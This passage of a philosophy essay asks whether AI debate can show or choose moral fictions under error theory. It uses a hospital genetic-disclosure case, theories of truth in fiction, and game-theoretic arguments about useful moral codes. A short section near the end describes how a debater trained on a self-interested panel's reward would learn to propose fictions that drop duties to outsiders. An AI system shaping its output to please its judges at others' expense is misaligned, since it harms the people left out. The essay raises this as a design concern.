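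A changed mind also doesn't show that someone has resolved a conflict among their commitments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and the advice influenced them whether or not it came with an argument. Researchers who want to know whether debate makes people more consistent should count the conflicts among people's commitments before and after it. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* counts a violation when one of a person's choices implies that *x* feels more right than *y* and another implies that *y* feels at least as right as *x*. A person can make up to 152 violations across its 21 scenarios. Researchers can count them without knowing the right answer to any scenario, which makes consistency much easier to test than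 moral accuracy.

### Too many consistent codes

A hospital whose only rule was to sell genetic results to the highest bidder would have a consistent code. Error theorists can't call the code wrong, but they can point out that nearly every patient would hate it. A hospital with no rules would also be consistent, so a judge who rewarded only consistency would encourage debaters to talk the committee out of its commitments. The judge should also reward proposals that preserve what the members still want after seeing the consequences.

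There are usually many such proposals. If *n* commitments conflict, and dropping any one of them would end the conflict, the committee has at least *n* ways to become consistent before anyone suggests an exception. It can't drop the fact that the patient refused. People can measure the size of a change differently, so choosing the smallest change isn't neutral. The exception in move 6 changes the consent rule less, while the one in move 7 preserves more of the warning rule. The committee would have to ask which exception it would rather adopt, and perhaps whether a different rule would be more useful than either.

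The order of the examples may influence that choice, as it did in the trolley studies. A committee may lean toward warning relatives if it first hears about the brother's surgery, and toward secrecy if it first hears about a patient whose family would disown her over a test result. Designers could run the debate in both orders with different groups and see whether the groups choose the same exception.

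Someone also has to decide whose commitments go into the store. The patient may never have accepted the warning rule, and the sister may reject the consent rule. Proving that the hospital's code is consistent gives neither of them a reason to follow it, and people can each hold consistent commitments and still disagree. Keeping separate stores for the patient, the sister and the committee would at least show where their commitments overlap. The patient might say, like most of the Australians in the survey on genetic risk, that a person with a preventable risk would want to hear about it. If a debater then asked why the sister is different, the patient could name a difference or let the doctor call her.

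## Can debate show what a moral fiction says?

Suppose the patient, the sister and the committee agree on enough to write down a few moral principles. If they are fictionalists, they now share a small moral fiction. A judge still can't establish that telling the sister is wrong, but might establish that it is wrong *according to the fiction*. In the same way, "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is false because Holmes never existed, but "According to the stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true. A reader who thinks the stories place him in Paris is mistaken.

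In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate helped people answer questions about science-fiction stories more accurately, so it seems to help with questions like this. But each question was about a single written story, and the researchers already had the answers. People who want to know what is true in a moral fiction may have neither a single text to consult nor known answers to check against.

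### Speaking about the fiction and speaking within it

Fictionalists disagree about what a person does when they call something wrong. According to content fictionalists, the speaker makes a claim about the moral fiction. When the doctor says "telling her is wrong", he means that it is wrong according to that fiction, and he believes what he says. Scott and Malcolm's *Religious fictionalism* explains that this view treats the sentence as containing an unspoken "true in the fiction that". *Moral Fictionalism versus the rest* (Restall, Nolan and West 2005) defends a proposal that philosophers usually classify as content fictionalism.

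Joyce is a force fictionalist. On his view, the doctor's words keep their ordinary meaning but the doctor asserts nothing, like an actor who confesses on stage to a murder. *The fictionalist's attitude problem* (2007) describes the same choice in terms of attitudes. A person who accepts that lying is wrong might believe that lying is wrong according to the moral fiction, or might take a belief-like attitude to the claim that lying is wrong.

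Unlike a content fictionalist's verdict, a force fictionalist's can't be true or false as it stands, because a judge who speaks within the pretence asserts nothing. But force fictionalists can also report on the pretence from outside it. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* gives an example from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Nobody accuses Austen of a falsehood for writing that Emma Woodhouse "had lived nearly twenty-one years in the world", but a reader who reports that Emma is fifty-one is wrong. Designers can therefore ask, "According to the agreed principles, would it be wrong to tell the sister?" Both kinds of fictionalist can treat the answer as an ordinary claim.

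### Beyond what is written

Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, but it is true in the stories that Holmes has one. A moral fiction would also have to include more than its text states, because no list of principles could cover every case.

*Truth in fiction* (Lewis 1978) gives the best-known account of such unstated truths. Roughly, what is true in a story is what would be true if someone were telling the story as known fact. More exactly, let *W* be the set of possible worlds in which someone tells story *F* as known fact. Then "in *F*, φ" is true when some world in *W* where φ is true is more like the actual world than any world in *W* where φ is false. Worlds where Holmes has a liver are more like ours than worlds where he lacks one, so he has one in the stories. The comparison doesn't settle whether his liver is of average size.

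Under this analysis, what is true in a story can depend on real facts that neither the author nor the readers knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewis's example of a story in which Holmes works out that a snake climbed down a bell-rope and killed someone. If real snakes of that species can't climb ropes, the analysis implies that Holmes is mistaken in the story, which seems absurd. Lewis therefore offered an alternative that replaces the actual world with the worlds in which the community's openly shared beliefs are true. These are beliefs that more or less everyone holds, and that more or less everyone thinks everyone else holds. φ is true in the story only if the comparison favors φ from every one of those worlds.

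Kendall Walton stated two similar principles without using possible worlds. Let *p*₁ … *pₙ* be the claims that are plainly true in the story. Under the Reality Principle, *q* is also true in the story whenever *q* would be true if *p*₁ … *pₙ* were. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, *q* is true in the story whenever the community where the story originated openly believed that *q* would be true if *p*₁ … *pₙ* were. Walton considered both to be rules of thumb. For example, zombies in a typical zombie story stumble rather than run because of a genre convention, even if the author never says so.

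### What the text settles about the sister

Suppose the agreed text reads: "It is wrong to reveal a patient's results without consent, unless the results show that someone else is in serious danger and a warning could help, in which case it is not wrong." The text doesn't mention relatives or genes.

In this fiction, whether the doctor would be wrong to tell the sister can depend on which principle we use. Under the Reality Principle, the real facts of inheritance apply, so the patient's result shows that the sister may carry the variant, and a warning could help her. If that counts as serious danger, telling her isn't wrong. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, what people commonly believe about inheritance applies instead. If the text came from a community that thought cancer never ran in families, the result would show nothing about the sister, and telling her would be wrong. A committee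 that advises real patients should presumably prefer the Reality Principle for medical facts.

A debate could provide good evidence about this answer. The system arguing for telling would quote the exception and show that the sister is at risk. The other would look for a passage that excludes relatives, or argue that the risk isn't serious. If a strong opponent searches a short text and finds no such passage, the text probably doesn't contain one.

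The doctor may also want to know whether it would be wrong to keep quiet. The text permits the call but doesn't require it. If error theory is true, the Reality Principle gives an odd result. Nothing is wrong in the actual world, so the worlds most like ours in which the text is true presumably contain no wrongs except those the text mentions. Keeping quiet would not be wrong, and neither would poisoning the sister, unless the text forbade it.

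The Mutual Belief Principle does better with moral assumptions. If nearly everyone openly believes that it is wrong to let someone die when a permitted phone call could save her, keeping quiet may be wrong in the fiction. If people disagree, the question stays open. So a committee could use the Reality Principle for facts and the Mutual Belief Principle for morals. But this would also bring the community's prejudices into the fiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the belief-based analysis makes it true in many older works that women are inferior to men, just because people openly believed it at the time.

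Error theory creates a further problem for Lewis. Joyce thinks we can make no sense of categorical reasons. If he is right, there may be no possible world in which someone tells a moral fiction as known fact, and on Lewis's original analysis every claim would then be true in that fiction. Some philosophers respond by adding impossible worlds to the analysis. The Mutual Belief Principle seems to avoid the problem, because it depends only on what people believe would follow from the text, and nobody believes that every claim would follow.

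### When the fiction does not say

Williams and Woodward, in *The Cognitive Role of Fictionality*, call a fiction incomplete about a claim when neither the claim nor its negation is true in it. If the committee's fiction is incomplete about whether keeping quiet is wrong, neither "keeping quiet is wrong" nor "keeping quiet is not wrong" is true in it. Because the second claim isn't true in the fiction, the doctor has no permission from it to keep quiet.

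The judge therefore needs another possible verdict, that the fiction leaves the question open. A debate with two assigned answers hides this possibility. One system argues that keeping quiet is wrong in the fiction, and the other argues that it is not wrong in the fiction. Both claims are false because the fiction settles neither, but one side has to win. Because the game is zero-sum, a system that admits the question is open gives up its best chance of winning.

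Probabilities don't fix this if they cover only two answers. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that keeping quiet is wrong in the fiction, a 10% chance that it is not wrong, and a 70% chance that the fiction leaves the question open. If the judge has to divide 100% between the first two in the same proportion, they will report 67% and 33%. The doctor would then think that keeping quiet is probably wrong in the fiction, when the fiction probably contains no answer.

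In the original design by Irving and colleagues, each system chooses its own answer, so both could answer that the fiction does not settle the question. Designers who prefer to assign sides could hold separate debates on "keeping quiet is wrong in the fiction" and "keeping quiet is not wrong in the fiction". In each debate, the opponent would only have to show that the text and the agreed principles for extending it don't support the claim, so if both claims lose, the fiction does not settle the question.

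Conflicts within a fiction need a different verdict. Conan Doyle places Dr Watson's only war wound in his shoulder in one story and his leg in another. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggests dividing an inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments and counting a claim as true if it is true in at least one. Suppose a moral fiction contains both the consent rule and the warning rule from the committee's earlier debate. Telling the sister is wrong in the fragment without the warning rule, and keeping quiet is wrong in the fragment without the consent rule. By this method, each system has defended a claim that is true in the fiction. Lewis had earlier counted only what is true in every fragment, which would leave both questions open. The verdict "the principles conflict" would be more useful to the committee than "the fiction does not say", because it identifies what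 needs revising.

Williams and Woodward think that a reader may fill a gap in a fiction by imagining, for example, that Moriarty has blue eyes, although the stories don't specify their color. But someone who decides that Deckard, the hero of *Blade Runner*, is an artificial human has missed the point of the film, which depends on uncertainty about what he is. A committee could similarly let each doctor fill a gap or ask them all to leave it open. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor who suspends judgment about the sister is keeping quiet in the meantime, whereas a viewer can suspend judgment about Deckard forever.

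Williams and Woodward prefer an account based on degrees of confidence. A viewer's confidence, within the pretence, that Deckard is artificial should match the evidence in the film. A judge could report a similar figure for keeping quiet, but would also have to say whether the fiction settles the question. Otherwise a figure of 50% could mean either that the fiction has no answer or that it has one the judge can't work out.

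### Writing the next chapter

If the committee adopts a verdict on a question the fiction left open, it adds to the fiction. Wildman and Woodward's *Interactivity, Fictionality, and Incompleteness* describes a similar case in the video game *Dark Souls*, where a player can kill or spare a character called Priscilla. A player who spares her makes it true in the story that she survives. Likewise, a committee that adopts the verdict "keeping quiet is wrong" makes it true in its own fiction from then on. The debate may have helped the committee decide, but it wasn't evidence of an answer that already existed. Another hospital could start with the same text and adopt the opposite verdict without misreading anything.

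Debate might also change a fiction before anyone adopts a verdict. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue in *Elusive Fictional Truth* (2022) that some claims are true in a fiction only by default, and can stop being true when someone draws attention to a possibility people had been ignoring. In a code of medical ethics written before genetic testing, it might be true by default that a patient's results concern only the patient. That may stop being true in the fiction once a debater points out that sisters share genes. Judges should record such changes, since a debater could otherwise win by raising far-fetched possibilities and presenting the result as what the text had always meant.

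The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a stricter account of how to extend a text in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagined novelists who write a book in turns, each trying to make the whole the best single novel it can be. A new chapter has to fit the earlier ones, and if several possible chapters fit, the author picks the one that makes the novel best. Dworkin thought judges should treat past legal decisions in this way.

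Suppose the hospital once required a doctor to warn a woman about her husband's infection, and forbade another to tell an employer about a worker's epilepsy. The system arguing for telling the sister could say that the hospital protects people from diseases they can avoid. The other could answer that the husband might have infected his wife, whereas the patient can't give the sister the variant. Both arguments fit the hospital's earlier decisions. A rule that let doctors sell test results would not fit them, so debate can exclude some answers even where it can't narrow them to one.

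Dworkin thought the question of which continuation is best is partly moral, and that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer. An error theorist can accept that a continuation must fit what came before, but can take "best" only to mean best for some aim. Until the committee names an aim, the accurate verdict is that the fiction does not settle which continuation is best.

### Whose fiction?

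Holmes fans can consult the stories, but morality has no agreed text. Lewis's postscripts suggest that a fiction doesn't need a single text. Fans of dragon stories combine what they learn from many storytellers, and it doesn't matter where they learned that dragons breathe fire. A moral fiction could similarly draw on professional codes, past rulings and common sayings.

In *Reasons for pretending and pretend reasons*, Lenman (2023) describes a household whose rules have developed over generations. Nobody there invented the rules, but the residents know them well, criticize them and hold meetings to revise them. Lenman uses the example against error theorists, because he thinks such a code can make sense without any dubious metaphysics. Fictionalists can still use it as an example of a fiction without an author. But a fiction that draws on more sources will contain more conflicts and give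 debaters more room to quote selectively. A short written text would make the judge's work easier.

People who accept different fictions may also talk past each other. If the patient means that telling is wrong according to one fiction and the sister means that it isn't wrong according to another, both may be right. This is mainly a problem for content fictionalists. A force fictionalist can say that the two are trying to make-believe incompatible things, although neither asserts anything. Content fictionalists can reply that people usually mean to refer to a shared fiction. Lenman suggests that moral speakers normally assume some common ground. Someone who argued in Parliament 200 years ago that women should vote may have thought the other members would agree if they carefully considered their own principles.

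That assumption can be false. Designers should name the fiction in the question so that the judge doesn't mistake two accurate reports for a disagreement. If the patient and the sister accept both reports, their remaining disagreement is about which fiction to use.

### What does "wrong" mean in the fiction?

Adding "according to the fiction" doesn't explain what "wrong" means. In *The Return of Moral Fictionalism*, Hussain (2004) argues that fictionalism is an interesting new option only if it offers a new account of what people think when they think they ought to do something, and that it doesn't offer one.

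Hussain's main example is Joyce, who analyzes a person's reasons in terms of what that person would want if fully informed and reflective. Joyce also thinks moral beliefs evolved partly because they motivate people when their desires weaken, as when a hunter comes home too tired to look after his children. Hussain asks why believing that an idealized version of himself wants him to look after them would help the hunter. It is unclear why this belief should move him more than the belief that the children want it. Joyce says that moral concepts carry a special authority, but Hussain thinks Joyce never explains what it is.

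The gap matters when fictionalists compare pretence with the alternatives. One alternative is to redefine "wrong" as, say, "bad for people's interests overall", and then believe that murder is wrong in that sense. Hussain complains that Joyce compares make-belief with giving up moral talk and with keeping false beliefs, but not with this kind of reform. Without an account of what the ordinary "wrong" adds to the redefined one, it is hard to see why pretending would work better.

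A revolutionary fictionalist might reply that the theory takes the meaning of moral words from error theory and recommends only a new attitude toward moral claims. Error theorists would then have to explain that meaning, but a debate judge may not need the explanation. Readers of *Harry Potter* can tell that Hermione is a witch without a theory of magic, and a judge can tell that the agreed text exempts warnings about serious danger without a theory of moral authority. The judge would need to know more in cases that depend on what wrongness involves, such as whether a doctor who does something wrong always deserves blame.

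Crispin Wright has raised a different worry, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (2011) extends to revolutionary fictionalism. If people have a workable standard for telling acceptable moral claims from unacceptable ones, why not say that claims that meet it are true? A committee that regularly used debate to find out what its fiction contains would have such a standard. An error theorist can answer that "telling is wrong", as people ordinarily mean it, implies that the doctor has a reason not to tell, whether or not he cares about the committee's text. The claim can fit the text without his having that reason, just as "a detective lived in Baker Street" can fit the Sherlock Holmes stories without being true. The committee could still decide to use "wrong" for whatever its text forbids. Its members would then have true beliefs about what is "wrong" in that sense,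 and would no longer need to pretend.

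## Can debate choose a moral fiction?

The patient and the sister can agree about what two moral fictions contain and still disagree about which to adopt. In one, it is wrong for doctors to reveal a patient's results without consent. In the other, it is wrong for them not to warn relatives who are in danger. If error theory is true, neither fiction is true, so a debater can't defend either as the correct account of right and wrong.

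Fictionalists usually answer that people should adopt whichever fiction is most useful. For example, Nolan (2012), in *Moral fictionalism*, says a moral fiction might help a society resolve its conflicts peacefully and help a person resist harmful temptations. Two AI systems could use evidence to debate whether a particular fiction has these effects, just as they could debate how many cancers screening prevents.

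Debaters would have little evidence to cite. Morris describes what may be the only study of whether people who put more emphasis on morality are also more violent. Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee found that seven of the ten countries that emphasized morality most had above-average support for violence, while eight of the ten that emphasized it least had below-average support. A debater could cite this against moral fictions in general, although violence might lead people to moralize rather than the reverse. The figures also don't compare moral codes, and a hospital committee choosing a fiction would need that comparison. Philosophers who discuss the choice therefore argue mostly from general claims about people's interests, and they disagree widely.

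### Staying close to present morality

Restall and colleagues expect the most useful fiction to resemble the morality people already have. In outline:

1. People should adopt the fiction that would be most useful.
2. It is easier to get people to adopt a fiction that resembles their present morality than to construct a new one.
3. So the most useful fiction is probably a close relative of present morality.

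Doctors already learn to protect confidentiality, so they could start make-believing tomorrow that breaking it is wrong. If they adopted a new fiction in which they had to phone every relative at risk, they would need training, and some might never feel motivated to follow the rule.

The philosopher Eline Gerritsen, who criticized this argument in 2023, accepts that people can't make-believe anything they like. Avoiding tax may be in a person's interest, but nobody could come to feel it was a moral duty. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a fiction's usefulness depends on more than how easily people can adopt it. If learning a new rule lowers a community's well-being by 5 units, and the rule then adds 1 unit a year, the community recovers the loss in five years. Fictionalists intend to keep their fiction for much longer, and they can bring up children on it. It would also be a remarkable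 coincidence if the moral beliefs people held before they accepted error theory were already the most useful ones.

Present morality may still be the best place for a debate to start. If someone proposes changing one rule, the debaters can look for hospitals that have changed it and compare the results. They can't do this for most of the entirely new codes a debater could invent, because nobody has tried them.

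### A contract behind a veil of ignorance

In *Utilitarianism for the Error Theorist*, Jaquet argues for the fiction whose general acceptance would maximize total well-being. Jaquet imagines contractors who choose a fiction for people in the real world to adopt. The contractors are perfectly rational and know everything about that world except which position each of them will occupy in it, a restriction philosophers call a veil of ignorance.

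1. Error theorists should adopt whichever fiction these contractors would pick.
2. Each contractor would pick the fiction that gives him or her the highest expected well-being.
3. That fiction is also the one that produces the most well-being in total.
4. So error theorists should adopt the fiction that produces the most well-being in total.

Jaquet uses "should" in the prudential sense, addressing error theorists who want to live in a society whose members cooperate and settle their conflicts peacefully.

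The third premise is a matter of arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of positions, and let *W*(*F*, *P*ᵢ) be the well-being of whoever occupies position *i* when people adopt fiction *F*. A contractor who has an equal chance of occupying each position expects

(1/*n*) × [*W*(*F*, *P*₁) + *W*(*F*, *P*₂) + … + *W*(*F*, *P*ₙ)].

This expected value is the total well-being divided by *n*, so the fiction with the highest total also has the highest expected value. In a world of ten people, a secrecy fiction might give each person a well-being of 50, for a total of 500. A warning fiction might give nine of them 60 and the tenth, a patient whose family disowns her over a test result, 20, for a total of 560. A contractor expects 50 from secrecy and 56 from warning, and so chooses warning.

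John Rawls, who made the veil of ignorance famous, didn't let his contractors know their chances of occupying each position. He thought they would then assume the worst and so choose secrecy, because its worst outcome is 50 rather than 20. On Jaquet's reading, Rawls withheld the probabilities because contractors who knew them would accept anything that maximized well-being, even slavery, which conflicts too sharply with our moral intuitions. Jaquet replies that error theorists have no reason to respect those intuitions, since they think all of them are mistaken. This is a good reply to Rawls, but it leaves error theorists with no moral objection to a fiction that permits slavery. They can only argue that such a fiction wouldn't maximize well-being.

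People who adopted Jaquet's fiction would follow simple rules, such as "torture is always wrong", instead of trying to calculate the best outcome in each case. The rules would probably have better results. Jaquet quotes Krister Bykvist's guess that when American military leaders did "utilitarian calculation" during the Vietnam War, they often skewed it in favor of American lives. Some of the rules might be less familiar, such as one requiring people to give a tenth of their income to charity.

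The first premise is harder to defend. Jaquet argues that everyone should adopt the same fiction, because people with different fictions would quarrel, talk past each other and be tempted to drop the pretence. They will all adopt the same one only if it is at least minimally attractive to each of them. Jaquet claims that only the contractors' choice meets this condition, since a fiction that one person picked for his own benefit wouldn't appeal to anyone else. But many fictions fall between these two. For example, all ten people might find the secrecy fiction acceptable, even though the contractors wouldn't choose it. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* notes that theories deriving rules from agreement between rational individuals generally struggle to find principles that are both appealing and singled out by prudence alone.

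The contractors' choice may even fail to meet the condition. If the patient whose family disowns her would have a well-being of 30 in a world with no moral fiction, she has no reason to adopt one that leaves her with 20. Jaquet says that the fiction will sometimes require sacrifices, but that the benefits of sharing it outweigh them. In this case, the patient's sacrifices would outweigh her benefits.

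### Duties to those who can't return them

Gerritsen thinks the most useful fiction would omit many duties that most people now accept:

1. Error theorists have only hypothetical reasons, so they should adopt the fiction that best satisfies their individual preferences.
2. Acting morally satisfies a person's preferences mainly because other people cooperate in return.
3. Distant strangers, animals and future people can't cooperate in return, and neither can some severely disabled people.
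4. So the most useful fiction contains no duties to distant strangers, animals or future people, and it protects severely disabled people only if enough others feel for them.

The argument relies on a comparison with David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier, who wasn't an error theorist, wanted to show that it is rational even for self-interested people to agree to moral constraints and comply with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that his contractors, unlike Jaquet's, know who they are and what they own. Each must benefit from including all the others, so the contract includes only those who can contribute something or at least threaten to disrupt the arrangement. Some critics find this unacceptable because it may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

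Such omissions look like evidence that Gauthier's theory of morality is false, but they aren't evidence against fictionalism, because fictionalists don't claim that their fiction is true. However, Joyce recommended fictionalism partly to reassure people that they could live much as before without moral belief, and that reassurance is false if Gerritsen is right.

In the gene case, much would depend on where the sister lives. If she lives nearby, she may become a patient herself, and the hospital's other patients may have relatives who could one day warn them. They all have something to gain from a rule that protects relatives. If she lives abroad, she can probably do nothing for them, and neither can any children who might inherit the variant from her. Gerritsen suggests that the doctor would then not think about her in moral terms, just as most people don't ask whether it would be right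 to go for a run. This is different from judging it right to ignore her.

### Choosing alone

Joyce asks which fiction a group should adopt, and Gerritsen accepts the question. Schwarz, in *Moral fictionalism, cooperation, and motivation*, thinks the more basic problem is that nobody can decide which fiction other people will adopt. A person can choose only his own, and perhaps influence others by what he supports in public.

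Schwarz compares this choice to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both act selfishly. Suppose two doctors who care only about themselves can each help the other with a difficult case. A doctor who helps loses 1 unit of well-being, and the other gains 3. Each doctor adopts and acts on either a cooperative fiction, in which refusing to help is wrong, or a selfish fiction, in which only his own good matters.

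| First doctor's fiction | Second doctor's fiction | First doctor gets | Second doctor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperative | Selfish | −1 | 3 |
| Selfish | Cooperative | 3 | −1 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 0 | 0 |

If the second doctor adopts the cooperative fiction, the first gets 3 by adopting the selfish one and 2 by adopting the cooperative one. If the second doctor adopts the selfish fiction, the first gets 0 by adopting the selfish one and −1 by adopting the cooperative one. The selfish fiction is better for the first doctor by 1 unit either way, and the same is true for the second. Both therefore adopt it and get 0, when they could each have had 2 by adopting the cooperative one. Schwarz concludes that the fiction that best serves a selfish person counts things as good only if they serve that person. Such a fiction would leave out colleagues and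 neighbors as well as foreigners and future people.

Jaquet's contractors avoid the dilemma because they choose one fiction for everybody, which real people can't do. A selfish person may agree that a shared fiction is better than none, but he does best if everyone else shares it and he doesn't.

Gauthier thought that cooperating is in a person's own interest because other people can often tell who is disposed to cheat. Suppose the second doctor helps unless he detects that the first is selfish, which happens with probability *q*. The first doctor then expects 3(1 − *q*) from the selfish fiction and 2 from the cooperative one, so the cooperative fiction is better for him if *q* is more than one third. Schwarz doesn't believe that cooperating is generally in a person's interest in everyday life, though he doesn't argue the point. It probably depends on the situation. Doctors on the same ward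 would soon notice if one of them never helped, but not if he stopped giving to famine relief. Gauthier's reply therefore works better for duties to colleagues than for duties to distant strangers, which is roughly where Gerritsen drew the line.

In 2013 Gauthier proposed a different conception of rationality, in which rational people look for outcomes where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Two selfish doctors don't achieve this, because both would go from 0 to 2 if they helped each other. But an error theorist like Joyce can't easily adopt this conception. He thinks a person's reasons depend on that person's own aims, and a selfish doctor serves his aims best by taking the other's help and giving none.

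A hospital can change a doctor's payoffs by fining him more than 1 unit whenever he refuses to help. Its committee makes a choice for a group, so Joyce's question suits the committee better than a single doctor. Still, the committee controls only what doctors have to do, and each doctor decides for himself what to make-believe. A doctor who adopts the selfish fiction will help only when he expects to be fined for refusing.

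### Caring about others

Schwarz thinks fictionalists have a better reply. They recommend whatever fiction best serves people's desires, and most people's desires aren't purely selfish. Suppose the first doctor values each unit of the second doctor's well-being as much as *w* units of his own. Helping lowers his own well-being by 1 unit and raises the second doctor's by 3, which is worth 3*w* to him, so he does better with the cooperative fiction if *w* is more than one third. Someone who cares enough about animals or future people can have a reason to include them in the fiction too.

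Gerritsen doubts that most people care enough. Research on empathy suggests that people feel more for those who resemble them or are in front of them. A photograph of one drowned refugee can move readers who ignore statistics about thousands. If *w* is 0.1 for a stranger abroad, giving her 3 units is worth only 0.3 to the doctor, who loses 1 by doing it.

Jaquet is more optimistic, and expects the best fiction to include duties to newborns, mentally disabled people and animals because most moral agents care about them somewhat. But the contract directly counts only the well-being of moral agents, so an animal's suffering matters in it only because people care about it. The organization Animal Ethics objects to a similar argument by Carruthers because a contract can protect beings who took no part in writing it, as when parents buy life insurance for their children. Parents do this because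 they love their children, though, so the example doesn't show that people would include a being they care nothing about.

Philosophers in Gauthier's tradition disagree about whether a contract should take people's concern for others into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ignoring it may produce a bargain that actual people, who do care about others, won't keep. Counting it lets others exploit those who care most, a particular danger for women in cultures that train girls to put other people first. Some preferences about other people are also hostile. A judge who counted every preference would have to count a patient's wish to see her sister suffer.

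Schwarz then raises a doubt about the whole reply. People may care about others partly because they believe that others matter morally, and fictionalists want them to drop that belief. If the doctor's *w* is 0.5, and 0.3 of it depends on his belief that his colleague has moral worth, then *w* falls to 0.2 when he accepts error theory, and the selfish fiction becomes better for him.

Fictionalists can't deny that moral beliefs affect desires, because if these beliefs had no effect, people would lose nothing in practice by giving them up and wouldn't need a fiction. The simplest explanation of the effect is that everyone has a fixed desire for whatever is morally good, but most people aren't like this. Schwarz compares such a desire to that of a believer who wants to obey God whatever God commands. The believer fasts on Fridays, but would eat pretzels instead if he came to think God wanted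 that. When Schwarz watches a film about factory farming, he wants the practice to stop, but not because he thinks it lacks some peculiar property that he desires. He doesn't see how anyone could sort such desires into those that rest on moral beliefs and those that don't.

Researchers might learn something by following people who come to accept error theory and seeing whether they care less about others afterwards. Williams remarks that philosophers who reject all normative judgements still seem to have their desires, which is a small, anecdotal start. Surveys of the general public would be weaker evidence because nearly everyone who answers them believes in morality. A debater who cites how much people care about strangers would still have to show that they would go on caring without that belief.

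### Instructions for the judge

The question "Which fiction is most useful?" has no answer until someone specifies how to measure usefulness and whose interests count. In the ten-person example, suppose the only people who use the hospital are the patient whose family disowns her and one of the nine who gain from the warning fiction. The other eight are relatives who live elsewhere.

| Measure | Whose interests count | Secrecy | Warning | Winner |
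|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | All ten people | 500 | 560 | Warning |
| Well-being of the worst-off person | All ten people | 50 | 20 | Secrecy |
| Total well-being | The two patients | 100 | 80 | Secrecy |

Two debaters could agree on all these numbers and still defend different fictions. A moral argument, such as that it is unfair to ignore the eight relatives, can't settle the matter, because error theorists think such claims are false and a judge who accepted one would be rewarding a falsehood. The committee could use its existing moral fiction, in which everyone probably counts, but a group whose fiction covered only its own members would get the opposite answer by the same method. The people who set up the debate have to decide what they want the new fiction to achieve and for whom, and put this in the judge's instructions.

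If they leave out the list, the judges may count only their own interests. Suppose a panel of current patients rewards whichever system proposes the fiction that would serve the panel best. A system trained on this reward would learn to propose fictions that place fewer burdens on the panel. It might drop the duty to warn relatives abroad, then the duty to keep records that only the next generation will need. In an ordinary debate, the other system could win by pointing out what its opponent had ignored. Here it would gain nothing by mentioning the relatives, because the panel wouldn't count ignoring them as a mistake. It might do better to propose dropping even more duties.

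Being on the panel doesn't guarantee protection either. Gerritsen notes that disabled people have good reason to want duties to disabled people in the fiction, but that a minority's needs carry no extra weight when a group chooses by its members' preferences. Designers who care about such people could have the debaters estimate the effects on each group separately, including relatives abroad and future children, before anyone adds them up. Panel members could still ignore those estimates, but they would know whom their choice was likely to hurt.

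### Why the fiction has to last

A committee that debated which fiction would be most useful each time a hard case came up would lose much of what makes a fiction useful. A cooperative fiction benefits the two doctors only if each can count on the other's help in future. If the first doctor reconsiders his fiction whenever it is his turn to help, he will always find that the selfish fiction is better for him by 1 unit. Patients would have a similar problem, because when they took a genetic test, they couldn't know which rule the hospital would apply to the result.

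Joyce (2024), in *Yes to moral fictionalism; no to religious fictionalism*, gives another reason. He argues that people sometimes achieve a goal only by not thinking about it. John Stuart Mill thought this was true of happiness. On Joyce's account, people satisfy their non-moral aims better when they think in moral terms. A doctor who asks in every case whether keeping a confidence would serve his aims is thinking about the aims Joyce wants him to forget. He may also skew the answer in his own favor, as Bykvist suspected the military leaders did.

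However, a fiction that never changed would keep its mistakes. Joyce wants people to treat their moral rules as final but to recalibrate them when they stop being useful. Morris suspects that people will find the rules less motivating if they know they can revise them. One compromise, which Jaquet takes from the utilitarian R. M. Hare, is to follow simple rules in daily life and assess them critically in calmer moments. A hospital could debate its fiction every five years, say, and have its doctors apply the current version in between. The debaters would have time to collect evidence about how the rules had worked, but the doctors would still know that the rules could change, so this wouldn't fully resolve Morris's worry.

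The doctor would then have to handle the sister's case under the rule in force when the patient refused. The committee could discuss the case at its next review, but by then the sister might have cancer. An exception for urgent cases could help her, but it would give debaters a reason to call every case urgent.

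## Does moral debate help people coordinate?

A committee can set rules only for its own hospital, and the patient and her sister may use different hospitals. Mackie thought people have morality largely because of difficulties like this. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that people care most about themselves and those close to them, and that the main function of morality is to counteract these limited sympathies. Serving this function doesn't make any moral claim true. According to The New York Review of Books, Mackie wanted philosophers to construct acceptable principles that constrain people's conduct, suit their lasting motives and counteract certain evils of human life.

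If morality is a tool for living together, an AI debate might help people use it even if no moral claim is true. Whether it would help depends on what stops people from agreeing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obstacle is that each player gains by cheating, but people can also fail to coordinate when nobody wants to cheat.

### Two clinics and one policy

Suppose the patient took her genetic test at one clinic and her sister is registered at another, and the two clinics share medical records. The first clinic does most of the testing and would prefer secrecy, so that patients keep coming. The second treats many people with cancer and would prefer to warn relatives. Both would rather have the same policy than different ones, because if the first promised secrecy and the second used the shared records to phone relatives, patients would stop trusting either clinic.

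| First clinic's policy | Second clinic's policy | First clinic gets | Second clinic gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Secrecy | 3 | 2 |
| Warning | Warning | 2 | 3 |
| Secrecy | Warning | 0 | 0 |
| Warning | Secrecy | 0 | 0 |

Once the clinics have the same policy, neither gains by changing its own, but getting to the same policy is difficult. If each clinic has to guess what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its favorite policy 60% of the time. Their policies then match only 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), and each clinic expects 1.2 units. Under either shared policy, even the clinic that prefers the other one would get 2 units.

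One way debate could help is by giving the clinics information. If the first clinic wants secrecy mainly because it fears that patients will avoid tests, good evidence that few would avoid them might lead it to value a shared warning policy at 4 instead of 2. Both clinics would then prefer warning.

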